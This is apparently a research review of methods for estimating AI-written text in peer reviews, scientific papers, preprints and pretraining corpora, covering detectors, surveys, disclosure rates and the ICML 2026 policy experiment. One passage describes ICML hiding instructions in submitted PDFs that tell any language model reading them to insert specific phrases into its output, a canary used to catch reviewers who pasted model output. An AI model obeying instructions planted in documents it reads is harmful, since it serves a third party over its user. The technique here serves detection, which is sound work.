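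In *Sem-Detect*, Duarte, Tufts and colleagues (2026) tried to determine whether the judgments in a review came from a model. Their detector splits a review into claims and compares each with those in three AI-generated reviews of the same paper. Different models tend to raise the same points, while people raise more of their own. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical in meaning, the typical AI-generated review scored about 0.73. Human reviews scored about 0.64, whether or not a model had polished them. The detector combines this measure with statistics on the wording, such as perplexity.

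On reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers, the two approaches gave very different results.

| Label | EditLens | Sem-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | 24% | 5% |
| AI-edited | 32% | 61% |
| Human | 44% | 34% |

AI-generated reviews that Sem-Detect missed explain only a little of the gap in the first row. Sem-Detect caught 91% of AI-generated reviews from the models it was trained on and 65% when both the model and the prompt were new to it. Correcting the 5% for a 65% detection rate, and ignoring false flags, gives about 8%. A share of 24% would mean that Sem-Detect caught only about one in five AI-generated reviews. This could happen if reviewers use models or prompts that produce less predictable points, but it is at least as likely that many reviewers supplied opinions and had a model write the text.

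Part of the difference in the last row arises because Sem-Detect labelled 35% of known human reviews as AI-edited. Correcting for that error alone raises its estimate of the share written by humans from 34% to about 53%. Around half of the reviews then show some AI involvement by either method.

Authors' complaints offer another check on Pangram's labels. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) found 58 cases at ICLR 2026 in which authors complained that a specific review was AI-generated. Pangram had labelled 50 of those reviews fully AI-generated and two fully human. If the authors had picked reviews at random, about 12 of the 58 would have had the fully AI-generated label. However, Pangram had published its results online, so some authors may have looked up the label before they complained.

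### Free detectors and edited reviews

Free detectors could not have produced a reliable count. *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (Yu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 of them using a collection of 788,984 reviews of ICLR and NeurIPS papers. According to the paper's description of the data, half of these are human reviews, although the abstract describes them all as AI-written. Five language models wrote the other half after being given the paper, the conference's guidelines and a human reviewer's decision.

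Binoculars was the best of the 18 detectors. With its threshold set to flag 1% of human reviews, it caught 45% of the reviews by GPT-4o, 77% of those by Claude and 86% of those by Gemini. None of the other 17 caught more than 20% from any of these three models. A count based on Binoculars would therefore depend heavily on which chatbot the reviewers used. With the threshold set to flag 0.1% of human reviews, Binoculars caught only 17% of GPT-4o's reviews.

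Yu and colleagues also built a detector, Anchor. To check a suspect review, it generates an AI review of the same paper and measures how similar the two are as a whole. At the 0.1% threshold, Anchor caught 64% of GPT-4o's reviews. The researchers then had a model edit human reviews to four different degrees and applied the 1% thresholds.

| Degree of AI editing | Flagged by Binoculars | Flagged by Anchor |
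|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| Moderate | 5.3% | 4.9% |
| Extensive | 9.4% | 9.7% |
| Maximum | 26.4% | 82.3% |

Neither detector flags most edited text until the model has rewritten nearly all of it. Anchor flagged only 19% of reviews that a model had written from a person's bullet points, whereas Pangram labelled 93% of similar reviews "AI" in tests by Saha and colleagues. The tests differ because the model was also given the paper in the Pangram test but not in the Anchor test. Still, if most reviewers who used AI at a conference worked from notes, the two detectors could give shares that differ several-fold even when both work as intended.

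### Nature Communications catches up

Shen and Wang (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, trained one classifier for ICLR and one for the journal *Nature Communications*, using human reviews from 2021 and reviews written by the language model DeepSeek Reasoner. They then applied each classifier to samples of later reviews without further training.

| Year | ICLR reviews flagged | *Nature Communications* reviews flagged |
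|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0.1% | 0% |
| 2023 | 0% | 0.3% |
| 2024 | 7.3% | 1.7% |
| 2025 | 20.0% | 12.3% |

The 20% and Pangram's 21% probably describe different reviews, so the similar figures don't necessarily confirm each other. The classifier flagged nothing for ICLR 2023, which suggests that the years are conference years, since that was the last conference whose reviews predate ChatGPT. If so, the 20% refers to reviews from late 2024, a year before the ones that Pangram counted. Either the share hardly grew in that year or the two detectors count different things.

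The second explanation is plausible because Shen and Wang used only one model to generate their AI reviews. Their classifier made no errors on 160 human and 160 DeepSeek reviews from 2021, but that test doesn't show how often it detects text from ChatGPT or Gemini. The classifier also labels every review as either human or AI, even if a person drafted it and a model polished it. Shen and Wang think their percentages mostly reflect reviews with little human editing and understate AI assistance.

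The result for *Nature Communications* is consistent with an earlier study by Liang and colleagues, which found no clear sign of ChatGPT in reviews from Nature Portfolio journals up to 2023. Shen and Wang flagged only one of 287 texts from that year. The largest rise came between the third and fourth quarters of 2024. Shen and Wang suggest that this rise may be connected with OpenAI's release of GPT-4o to free users in May 2024, though a single coincidence in timing is weak evidence. The finding by Liang and colleagues was therefore probably correct for its period and out of date within two years.

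The 2025 figure of 12% is less certain. It comes from 50 flagged texts out of 406, so chance alone gives it a margin of error of about three percentage points. The 406 texts are also fewer than the roughly 500 papers Shen and Wang say they sampled per year. A "review" in the journal data may therefore be a file containing all the reports on one paper, and the share of reviewers could then differ from the 12% of files.

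### Whether AI-assisted reviews raise scores

Reviews written with AI tend to be more favourable. Emi found that ICLR 2026 reviews with more AI-generated text gave higher scores on average, and concluded that reviewers were letting the model judge the papers as well as write the reviews. But the averages cover different papers, so they can't establish this. Reviewers who used AI may have reviewed better papers.

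Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Review Lottery*, avoided that problem by comparing reviews of the same paper. They ran GPTZero on all 28,028 reviews for ICLR 2024 and subtracted its false positive rate, measured on reviews written before ChatGPT. They estimated that at least 15.8% of the reviews were AI-assisted, more than twice the share that Shen and Wang's classifier found for the same conference. This is consistent with Liang and colleagues' estimate that 10.6% of sentences came from a model, if models wrote about two thirds of the sentences in AI-assisted reviews.

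AI-assisted reviews gave scores 0.14 points higher on average than human reviews of the same paper, on a scale from 1 to 10. When the two scores differed, the AI-assisted review gave the higher one 53.4% of the time. The effect is small but statistically significant (p = 0.002).

To test whether this changed decisions, Russo Latona and colleagues matched each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review with a similar paper that had only human reviews and the same scores except for one. For example, a paper with human scores of 5 and 6 and an AI-assisted score of 8 could match a paper with human scores of 5, 6 and 7. The papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. Among borderline papers, whose shared scores averaged between 5 and 6, the difference was 4.9 points. The conference accepted 73.6% of the borderline papers that had only human reviews.

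Russo Latona and colleagues call this a causal effect, but their design controls for the paper and not for the reviewer. People who use a chatbot may be more lenient or less sure of the subject, in which case they would have given higher scores anyway. There is some evidence that the models contribute to the higher scores. Yu and colleagues found that language models rated papers higher than people did for soundness, presentation and contribution, even when the overall recommendation was the same. Comparing the scores the same reviewers gave before and after they started using AI would show how much of the difference comes from the tool.

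### Two methods on the same arXiv abstracts

Elazar and Antoniak compared the adjective-based mixture model of Liang and colleagues with Pangram by applying both to arXiv abstracts. They separated review papers, which here include literature surveys and position papers, from all other papers.

| Computer-science abstracts | Mixture model, corrected | Pangram |
|---|---|---|
| Review papers, 2023 | 12.9% | 7.4% |
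| Review papers, 2025 | 28.2% | 43.3% |
| Other papers, 2023 | 6.2% | 2.7% |
| Other papers, 2025 | 18.9% | 23.3% |

The mixture-model figures needed correcting because the method also put the AI share of abstracts from 2020 to 2022 at 13.1% for review papers and 1.9% for other papers, while Pangram flagged none of them. A likely reason is that survey authors have always favoured adjectives such as "comprehensive", which the method treats as evidence of AI.

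Elazar and Antoniak treated the two old rates as false-positive rates and used the Rogan-Gladen adjustment to correct each group separately. The corrected 28.2% implies a raw estimate of about 37.6%, since (0.376 − 0.131) / (1 − 0.131) = 0.282. Without separate corrections, the method would have exaggerated the difference between review papers and the rest.

The 1 in the denominator reflects an assumption that the method misses no AI text. If it detects only 75% of AI text, the estimate for review papers in 2025 becomes 0.245 / 0.619, or about 40%, close to Pangram's figure. The method's sensitivity may well have fallen as the older marker adjectives became less common in AI text, while Pangram Labs kept updating its detector. This would explain why the mixture model gives a lower figure than Pangram in 2025, but not why it gives a higher one in 2023. In 2023 more authors may have used AI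 on only a sentence or two, which would shift the adjective counts while Pangram still classified the abstract as a whole as human-written.

Part of the gap may also be noise. To save money, Elazar and Antoniak ran Pangram on only 100 computer-science papers a month. About 8% of the field's papers in 2025 were review papers, so the 43.3% figure for reviews probably rests on fewer than 100 abstracts and has a margin of error of about ten points. Their estimated totals for 2025 also imply Pangram rates of 39% for review papers and 19% for other papers, both lower than the rates they report. At the implied rates, the two methods would agree almost exactly on papers other than reviews. Pangram gave the researchers free credits for the work.

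Both methods find more AI text in review papers, which supports arXiv's reason for restricting them. But review papers are a small share of computer science papers. By Pangram's count, about 4,800 AI-generated review papers appeared on arXiv in 2025, compared with 26,800 other AI-generated papers. Elazar and Antoniak conclude that the restriction would save moderators little work and mostly affect a few fields. Review papers make up 49% of the Computers and Society category but only 2% of Computer Vision.

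### A medical journal

Detector counts in medicine are lower. Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, ran Originality.ai on the full text of 7,251 articles in *JAMA Network Open* and counted an article if the detector classified more than 10% of it as probably AI text. The share rose from 0% in January 2022 to 11.3% in March 2025. It varied between 0% and 2.2% in the months before ChatGPT became popular, so the rise is real, but the first small increases are indistinguishable from errors. Over the whole period, the detector flagged 6.7% of invited commentaries and 2.2% of original research articles.

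These figures are far below the estimates of Holzwarth and colleagues for full biomedical papers, 52% in 2024 and 77% in 2025. Those estimates count any trace of AI editing, whereas Originality.ai requires a tenth of the text. The detector may also miss many papers. Only 15 articles disclosed that their authors had used a language model for the writing, and it flagged six of them. If 40% were its true sensitivity and 1% its false-positive rate, the share in March 2025 would be

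(0.113 − 0.01) / (0.40 − 0.01) ≈ 0.26

or 26%. With only 15 articles, however, the sensitivity could lie anywhere between about 16% and 68%, which gives a share between 15% and 67%. The authors who disclosed AI use may also have used it too lightly to reach the 10% threshold. Wolfrath and colleagues therefore did not attempt this correction.

### From counting papers to rejecting them

After Pangram published its count, ICLR (2025) announced that it would use detectors only to select papers and reviews for closer checking. It would act against a paper only if a senior reviewer found concrete evidence, such as invented references. In a later account, ICLR described the accuracy of detectors as "far from perfect". The organisers ran two detectors on every review and told the area chairs, who oversee each paper's review, which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-generated. The area chairs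 then judged whether those reviews were poor, so a good review written with a model's help could pass.

The organisers of the position-paper track at NeurIPS 2026, which takes papers that argue for a view, required authors to write their papers substantially themselves and to use AI only for copy-editing or similar minor changes. They then ran the detector Pangram on all the submissions. NeurIPS (2026) reports in *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* that it rejected 178 papers (18.4%) and asked for evidence that another 123 (12.7%) had followed the rule.

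Pangram divides a paper into passages of 250 to 350 words and reports the percentage of passages it flags. The organisers ran it on other collections of papers for comparison, including those from FAccT, a conference on fairness and accountability in computing.

| Papers | At least 50% flagged | At least 90% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS position papers, 2025 | 28.5% | 11.9% |
| NeurIPS position papers, 2026 | 70.5% | 42.7% |
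| NeurIPS datasets track, 2025 | 5.6% | 0.8% |
| NeurIPS datasets track, 2026 | 43.7% | 9.3% |
| FAccT, 2022 | 0% | 0% |
| FAccT, 2025 | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The steep rise in the datasets track suggests that AI writing spread quickly in one year even outside opinion pieces. But Pangram can flag a long passage even when a model wrote only part of it, so the organisers repeated the analysis of the position papers with passages of about 100 words. The share of papers with at least 90% flagged fell from 42.7% to 12.7%. Shorter passages also made Pangram miss more AI text, and only seven of the ten papers that the organisers had ChatGPT write in full reached 90%.

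They based their decisions on the shorter passages and on other evidence.

| Text flagged | Other evidence | Papers | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | None needed | 77 | Rejected |
| 80% or more | An author had several solo papers or another rejected paper | 79 | Rejected |
| 50% or more | Authors denied using AI or did not say | 22 | Rejected |
| 80% to 90% | None | 123 | Evidence requested |

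The dispute over false positives is about which kind of error matters. The organisers cite a false-positive rate below 0.1%, and Pangram didn't flag half or more of the text in any of the 159 FAccT papers from 2022. But that result only shows how Pangram treats writing without AI. The rule allowed copy-editing, so an author who wrote the whole paper and had a model tidy it would also be innocent.

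The organisers tested this by having GPT-5.5 work on passages from ten of the older papers. Pangram flagged none of the passages edited in permitted ways, and it flagged the kinds of AI writing that the rule clearly banned. But with ten passages per kind of editing, a true error rate as high as 26% could produce no errors. In their larger test, Saha and colleagues found an error rate of 3.1% on polished reviews.

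Saha and colleagues point out that this rate applies to a single passage. If errors on different passages were independent, a polished paper with 60 passages would have about two flagged by mistake and practically no chance of reaching 50%, so mistaken rejections would be unlikely. However, one author's style may trigger the detector throughout a paper. In the extreme case, where either all of a paper's passages are flagged or none are, 3.1% of polished papers would fail, or up to 30 of the track's 969 submissions if every author had polished. Researchers could test which case is closer to the truth by polishing complete papers from before ChatGPT and counting how many cross the 80% line.

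The organisers accepted that they could not always tell careful AI users from careless ones, and put the burden of proof on authors. Authors asked for evidence had until 15 June 2026 to supply an online version history showing the paper before and after the AI edits, with an analysis showing that the edits had added no new substance. An author who had followed the rule but kept no earlier drafts could not meet this requirement. Authors had no ordinary right to appeal the 178 rejections.

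## Surveys, disclosures and a randomised experiment among reviewers

Researchers use detectors and word counts to infer how a finished text was written. They can also ask people whether they used a language model, count the papers that declare AI use, or randomly assign reviewers different rules and compare their reviews. These approaches don't require knowing how models write, but they depend on people answering honestly and following the rules.

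### The ICML 2026 experiment

The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 24,661 papers and had 17,886 reviewers. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) compared two policies in the conference's main track. The conservative policy banned language models at every stage of reviewing, except for inadvertent use through tools such as grammar checkers. The permissive policy let reviewers use a model to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

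For 29% of the main-track papers, the authors insisted on the ban. Kim and colleagues randomly assigned 10% (1,686) of the other 16,877 papers to the ban and left the rest under the permissive policy. Separately, they randomly assigned 1,008 reviewers to the ban and 912 to the permissive policy. These reviewers would accept either policy, and their own papers all allowed the permissive one. Because 940 papers had reviewers from both groups, the researchers could compare reviews of the same paper.

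| Outcome | Papers moved to the ban | Papers under the permissive policy | Same paper, permissive minus ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% | – |
| Average score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 | 0.002 |
| Reviewer's confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 | 0.004 |
| Length in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 | 199 |
| Area chairs' quality rating (−2.5 to 2.5) | −0.05 | 0.03 | −0.007 |

The permissive policy had almost no effect on decisions, scores or confidence, but reviews written under it were 5.5% to 7% longer. Area chairs rated these reviews slightly higher when Kim and colleagues compared reviews across papers. Half of that difference disappeared after adjusting for length, and there was no difference between reviews of the same paper.

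### A small policy effect can hide a larger effect of AI use

The experiment randomly assigned reviewers to a ban on AI use or a more permissive policy, but many broke the rules. Kim and colleagues ran Pangram on 500 reviews from each group. It classified 48.2% of reviews as human-written under the ban and 35.4% under the permissive policy. The ban therefore reduced the share of reviews containing AI text by only 13 percentage points, from about 65% to 52%.

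If the policy affects reviews only by changing whether people use a model, then

policy effect = (AI share under the permissive policy − AI share under the ban) × effect of AI use

If using a model raised a reviewer's score by half a point, the policy would raise the average score by only 0.128 × 0.5 = 0.06 points. The experiment could easily fail to detect this, since the 95% interval for the difference in scores on the same paper runs from −0.07 to 0.07. Dividing that interval by 0.128 gives a range of about −0.5 to +0.55 points for the effect of AI use.

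The comparison between papers is more precise because it includes more papers and the AI share changed by 22 points. It narrows the range to about −0.1 to +0.2. That range still includes the 0.14-point effect that Russo Latona and colleagues found on ICLR's ten-point scale, which is about 0.08 on ICML's six-point scale.

The results for acceptance are harder to reconcile with that earlier study. Papers had 3.8 reviews on average, so the permissive policy added about 0.8 reviews with AI text per paper. If each of those reviews had raised a paper's chance of acceptance by the 3.1 percentage points estimated at ICLR, the acceptance rate would have been about 2.6 points higher under the permissive policy. It was 0.5 points lower, with a margin of error of about 2.2 points. This is evidence against an effect that large, at least for the kind of AI use the permissive policy encouraged.

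Kim and colleagues argue that non-compliance alone can't explain the near-zero effects, because the policy did change how many reviewers used a model. But it changed that share by only 13 to 22 percentage points, which shrinks any effect of AI use to between about an eighth and a fifth of its size. The difference in review length shrinks in the same way, so an average increase of 199 to 250 characters across all reviews would mean 1,100 to 1,600 extra characters in each additional review with AI text, a third or more of the usual length. The true figure is lower if the policy also led reviewers to use models in ways that Pangram can't detect.

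The experiment also can't measure the effect of reviewers who have a chatbot write the whole review regardless of the rules, and these may be the reviewers authors worry about most. Random assignment puts equal numbers of them in both groups, so their effect cancels out when the groups are compared.

### What ICML reviewers admitted

In July 2026 Kim and colleagues invited ICML's reviewers and area chairs to take an anonymous survey. They received 1,486 complete responses, from about 7.5% of the people in those roles. They excluded reviewers whom the conference had already caught breaking the ban.

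The survey asked reviewers whether they had used a language model "at any point" in the review process. Among the 732 who said they had worked under the ban, 22.5% said yes. Among the 425 under the permissive policy, 91.5% said yes, and 36.5% reported at least one use that the policy explicitly disallowed. The most common disallowed uses were brainstorming feedback or questions (24.2%), drafting an outline or part of the review (16.2%) and identifying the paper's strengths or weaknesses (14.8%). Many reviewers blamed their workload or said they were unsure of the limits.

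Another 22.8% of the permissive group had a model expand their notes into full text, a use the policy didn't mention. In tests by Saha and colleagues, Pangram labelled nearly all such reviews "AI". The survey therefore supports the suspicion that some reviews detectors label AI-generated contain a person's own opinions.

The survey figure for AI use was higher than Pangram's under the permissive policy and lower under the other policy. Under the permissive policy, more than 90% of respondents reported using a model, but Pangram found AI text in only about two thirds of reviews. This gap is easy to explain, because using a model to understand a paper adds no AI text to the review, and a reviewer who used one on a single paper still counts as a user in the survey.

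Under the ban, 22.5% of respondents reported using a model, but Pangram found AI text in about half of the randomised group's reviews. It found AI text even in 41% of reviews by people who had asked to work under the ban. If reviewers write similar numbers of reviews, the share who use AI must be at least the share of reviews with AI text. Some of these reviewers may have used a grammar checker without realising that it contained a language model, which the policy excused. Otherwise, many people who broke the ban must have ignored the survey or denied using a model. Pangram's false positives probably explain little of the gap, since it flagged almost no ICLR reviews from 2022.

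ICML's own enforcement provides similar evidence. The organisers hid instructions in each PDF telling language models to include two particular phrases, chosen at random from about 170,000, in their output. A review containing both was almost certainly written by a model that had read the file. The test flagged 1.5% of about 53,000 reviews under the ban, and the conference rejected 497 papers submitted by the reviewers responsible. It also flagged 2.9% of about 34,000 reviews under the permissive policy, where nobody was punished. Reviews under the ban were therefore flagged about half as often as the others, although survey respondents under the ban reported using a model only a quarter as often. This difference suggests that the survey understates use under the ban, though the two ratios need not match because the test detects only people who upload the file and copy the model's output.

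About 76% of respondents who had used a model said that it improved their reviews. Area chairs, however, saw little or no difference between the two policies. The policies changed AI use only modestly, so the area chairs' assessments don't prove the respondents wrong, but the respondents' answers are weak evidence that reviews improved.

### Publishers' surveys of reviewers

ICML is a single conference in a field that adopted AI early. Publishers have surveyed reviewers more widely, but there is less information about who answered. The survey that Miryam Naddaf reported in *Nature* comes from Frontiers, an open-access publisher that wants researchers to use AI more. According to its announcement, *Most peer reviewers now use AI, and publishing policy must keep pace* (2025), Frontiers surveyed 1,645 active researchers in May and June 2025 and found that 53% of reviewers used AI. The announcement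 doesn't give a response rate.

The survey question was "How often do you use AI tools when peer reviewing articles?", according to a copy of the full report on a Chinese website, *科研与出版领域的负责任创新研究报告* (2025). The 53% therefore probably includes people who rarely use AI, and the report describes regular use as limited. Use ranged from 31% in North America to 77% in China, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Growth in Use of AI by Peer Reviewers* (2026), so a sample with more Chinese researchers would have given a higher total.

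NISO adds that 59% used AI to write reports. This must be a share of AI users, since only 53% of reviewers used AI at all, which would mean that about 31% of all reviewers had used it for writing. Shen and Wang's classifier flagged well below that share, 12% of *Nature Communications* review files in 2025, but it mostly detects text that a model wrote in full. The two results are compatible if many reviewers only polish their text with AI or use it for only some reviews.

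*AI and Peer Review 2025* (2025) reports a survey by IOP Publishing, which publishes physics journals, and is unusual in giving the response rate. In August 2025, IOP contacted 30,570 recent authors and reviewers, of whom 348 (1.1%) answered. Of those who answered, 32% "admit using AI tools" to support their reviewing. The most common use was to improve the flow and grammar of a review they had already written.

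So few people answered that a modest difference in willingness to respond could change the result considerably. The true share would be 19% if AI users were twice as likely to answer as other people, and 48% if they were half as likely. UKSG's *How is AI used in peer review?* compares IOP's result with 12% in a 2024 survey by another publisher, Wiley, and notes that the difference could reflect growth in AI use or the habits of physical scientists.

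### Surveys of authors

Holzwarth and colleagues collected surveys that asked authors about uses of AI likely to change a paper's wording. A selection shows how much the answers depend on which use a survey asked about.

| People surveyed | Survey date | Use of a language model | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,838 postdocs | June–July 2023 | Refining text | 20% |
| 2,165 authors in PubMed | July–August 2023 | Writing or editing manuscripts | 22% |
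| 816 researchers | November 2023–April 2024 | Fixing grammar or rephrasing | 50% |
| The same 816 | November 2023–April 2024 | Drafting paragraphs from ideas | 21% |
| 5,229 researchers | Published 2025 | Editing a paper | 28% |
| The same 5,229 | Published 2025 | Writing a first draft | 8% |
| 341 to 557 people in academia, healthcare and other fields | July–August 2025 | Copyediting, translation and other writing help | Over 70% |

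The results for 2023 are close to the 19% of full biomedical papers in which Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of AI writing that year. The agreement is rough, because someone who has tried a model may not have used it on a given paper, and papers appear months after their authors write them.

The figure of over 70% comes from Wiley. Its announcement, *AI Adoption Jumps to 84 Among Researchers* (2025), describes 2,430 respondents, far more than the 341 to 557 listed for the question on writing help. The 84% in the title covers AI use of any kind, so it can't be compared with estimates based on text. Holzwarth and colleagues' list gives no response rates.

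They argue that the 70% supports their estimate of 89% for full papers in December 2025, because people tend to under-report AI use and surveys ask only about particular tasks. The share of papers could also exceed the share of people because a paper can have several authors. If 70% of researchers use a model for writing and two authors independently work on each paper, at least one of them is a user on 91% of papers. But users don't necessarily use a model on every paper, which lowers the share. The survey makes an estimate of 89% believable, but it is equally compatible with 60%.

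The surveys conflict with any claim that most papers are entirely machine-written. In *Nature*'s survey of 5,229 researchers, only 8% had used AI to draft a manuscript, although 65% considered generating text with AI ethically acceptable. *Peer review in the age of AI* reports that most of those who had used it did not disclose it. The survey is too old to settle how common full drafting is now, but it shows why a high share of papers with some AI writing need not mean a high share written by AI.

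### How few papers declare AI use

A disclosure in a paper is better evidence about that paper than a survey answer. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, searched the full texts of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed using AI for writing, about 0.1%. The rate rose from 0.01% at the start of 2023 to 0.43% two years later.

About 70% of the 5,114 journals He and Bu examined had a policy on AI, and nearly all of those required disclosure. Yet estimated AI use grew at a similar rate in journals with and without a policy. About two thirds of the disclosing papers appeared in journals with a policy, roughly the same as those journals' share of the total, so there is little sign that the policies made disclosure more common. He and Bu didn't know when each journal had introduced its policy, so the policies may have been too new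 to affect many of the papers.

He and Bu estimate that AI use exceeded disclosure by about 40 to 1 in early 2025. This implies an AI share of about 17%, which they estimated with a statistical method similar to Liang and colleagues'. If the 17% is a share of text, the share of papers with some AI text is higher and the gap is wider. But He and Bu counted declarations only in the methods and acknowledgements, while many journals ask for them in a separate section before the references. Their 0.1% figure is therefore probably too low even as a count of declarations.

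Authors may not disclose AI use because they fear that editors and reviewers will think less of their work, or because they don't know whether light editing counts. The rules often give little guidance. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) found that 35 of 65 computer-science conferences had a disclosure policy, but none of the policies of the field's four major societies specified what details a disclosure should include. An author can comply by naming ChatGPT without saying whether it corrected punctuation or wrote the discussion section.

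Declarations are more common in medRxiv preprints, which authors post before journal review. *em—ergence of the em—dash* (Czuma, 2026) found them in 0.53% of preprints from 2023, 1.22% from 2024 and 3.61% from 2025. The program that identified them was right in about 80% of the cases it flagged and found 82% of the real ones. These errors nearly cancel out, so the true rate of declarations for 2025 is about 3.5%. This is a minimum for AI use, because nothing forces authors to declare it.

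### Em-dashes in papers that declare AI use

Czuma mainly studied punctuation. Language models are known for using many em-dashes, the long dashes that set off part of a sentence. PubMed removes most of them when it standardises text, but medRxiv's files preserve them. In 69,632 preprints, the share of Discussion sections with at least one em-dash stayed near 4% until 2023, then rose to 8.0% in 2024 and 20.3% in 2025. The share barely changed in acknowledgements and data statements, where authors have little reason to use a model, so a change in how medRxiv processes files can't explain the rise.

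Some authors declare AI use, so Czuma could check whether em-dashes are more common in texts that a model probably helped write. In 2025, 32.1% of preprints with a declaration had an em-dash in the Discussion, compared with 19.9% of the rest. The difference is in the expected direction, but the check is weak because Czuma added it after seeing the main results and used a program to identify the declarations. Em-dashes and declarations were also both becoming more common during 2025, so preprints from late in the year were more likely to have both, even if the two were unrelated.

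The declaring papers can also supply the missing number in the share equation, the rate *m* at which a sign appears in AI-edited text. With *r* = 20.3%, *h* = 4.2% from before ChatGPT and *m* = 32.1%,

a = (0.203 − 0.042) / (0.321 − 0.042) ≈ 0.58

or 58% of Discussion sections in 2025. Chance variation in *m* alone gives a range of about 50% to 67%. Correcting for papers that the program wrongly identified as declaring AI use lowers the estimate to about 52%. Holzwarth and colleagues estimated 68% for Discussion sections in published biomedical papers that year, so two very different methods both suggest that more than half contained AI writing.

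That agreement depends on authors who declare AI use being typical of all who use it, and they may not be. The 58% is too low if people tend to declare only heavy use, because declared papers then contain more em-dashes than the average AI-edited paper, and too high if the most careful authors declare even light polishing. The method also fails for 2023, when em-dashes were hardly more common than before ChatGPT, although other methods already found AI writing. Early versions of ChatGPT may have used fewer em-dashes.

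About 25% of the 57 preprints from 2025 that explicitly denied using AI had an em-dash in the Discussion. At the old human rate, two or three of them would have had one. Some of these authors may have used a model anyway, or the program may have misread their statements. But people may also have started using more em-dashes. If the human rate had risen to 10%, the estimate for 2025 would fall from 58% to 47%.

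## What a rising share means for pretraining data

About 24% of eligible Common Crawl pages contained AI text in August 2026, according to Visokay and colleagues. The share in pretraining data can be much lower or much higher, because developers combine many snapshots, discard most pages and add text from other sources.

### From crawled pages to training text

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes the training data for an open language model. Most of the text comes from 104 Common Crawl snapshots from mid-2013 to late 2024, which contained 252.6 billion documents before filtering. AI text averaged about 6.5% of pages between early 2023 and early 2025. If a sixth of the documents came from that period and the rest contained no AI text, the AI share of the whole pool was about 1%.

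Removing duplicates would raise that figure. Common Crawl saves many pages repeatedly, and developers usually keep only one copy of each. Suppose a human-written page from 2015 appears in 50 snapshots and an AI page from 2024 appears in five. The AI page accounts for 9% of the copies but half the text that remains after deduplication.

Developers also add books, code and other material. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) presents an eight-terabyte corpus of public-domain and openly licensed text in which web pages are one of several sources. If web pages with an AI share of 24% make up half of a corpus and the other half contains no AI text, the overall share is 12%. The overall share is higher if the other half also contains AI text, as it may when it includes scientific papers. Developers value these papers as training text, and Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that 77% of full biomedical papers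 from 2025 contain some AI writing.

Some developers add AI text to training data on purpose. *Recycling the Web* (2025) uses a language model to rewrite documents that a quality filter discarded, then adds the improved versions back to the training data. According to Hugging Face, Microsoft trained its Phi-3 models on heavily filtered web pages and text from language models. A corpus like this can contain more AI text than its source web pages do.

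### Would quality filters remove AI text?

AI text is most common on sites that few others link to, so developers could avoid some of it by favouring well-linked sites. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) reports that researchers have already tried PageRank as a filter for training data. The figures from Visokay and colleagues imply that filtering this way would also remove a lot of other text. Keeping only the best-linked 1% of domains would discard 70.5% of eligible pages and lower the AI share from 24% to about 17%. Keeping only the top tier would lower it to 11.6% but discard 97% of the pages.

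Most filters select pages based on the text itself. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes the usual method. Developers train a classifier to distinguish a small high-quality collection from ordinary web pages, score every page by how closely it resembles that collection, and keep a chosen fraction of the pages, taking those with the highest scores.

Such a classifier may prefer AI text because the high-quality collection can come from a language model. For the DCLM corpus, researchers used model-generated instruction data as the good examples and raw web pages as the bad ones, according to *Train a Unified Multimodal Data Quality Classifier with Synthetic Data* (2025). *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) found that a classifier for educational quality gave text a higher score after it was rephrased in the style of Wikipedia. Chatbots also tend to write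 in this tidy, explanatory style.

This preference matters because a quality filter can remove most of a corpus. Hugging Face had Meta's Llama 3 model rate about 500,000 web texts for educational value from 0 to 5, then trained a small classifier to reproduce the ratings. Keeping only documents that scored 3 or more removed 92% of the company's FineWeb corpus and left 1.3 trillion tokens.

Suppose 33% of the pages going into such a filter are AI text. If the filter keeps 4% of the AI pages and 10% of the human ones, the AI share falls to 16%. If it keeps 12% of the AI pages and 6% of the human ones, the share rises to 50%. Both versions discard 92% of the pages, so a filter's strictness doesn't determine whether the AI share rises or falls.

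In 2024, Hugging Face looked for AI text in FineWeb by counting seven expressions typical of ChatGPT, such as "rich tapestry" and "it's important to note", in each snapshot. Their frequency stayed about constant until early 2023 and then rose steeply. The company had also trained two small models on each of 96 filtered snapshots, and the most recent snapshots gave some of the best results. It concluded that AI text was at least not doing drastic harm, but warned that this might not hold for much larger training runs.

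*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) reports that developers' filters also let through some machine-made filler, including one page in FineWeb. None of these results gives the AI share of a finished corpus. Researchers could estimate it by running a detector on random pages taken before and after filtering.

### Filtering with a detector

Developers could also use a detector to remove AI text directly. Take 1,000 English-only pages, of which 330 are AI text, and the error rates of open Pangram, a sensitivity of 72.5% and a false-positive rate of 4.5%. The detector removes 239 of the AI pages (330 × 0.725) and 30 of the 670 human ones (670 × 0.045). That leaves 91 AI pages and 640 human pages, so 12.4% of the remaining text is still AI text. In general,

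remaining share = a(1 − m) / [a(1 − m) + (1 − a)(1 − h)]

where *a* is the AI share before filtering, *m* the sensitivity and *h* the false-positive rate.

| 1,000 pages of each kind | AI pages | AI pages removed | Human pages removed | AI share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 330 | 239 | 30 | 12.4% |
| English only, with 93% sensitivity | 330 | 307 | 30 | 3.5% |
| English and another language | 202 | 146 | 227 | 8.9% |
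| No English | 170 | 62 | 8 | 11.6% |

The second row may be more realistic for English, because the figure of 330 comes from a model in which open Pangram catches about 93% of recent AI pages.

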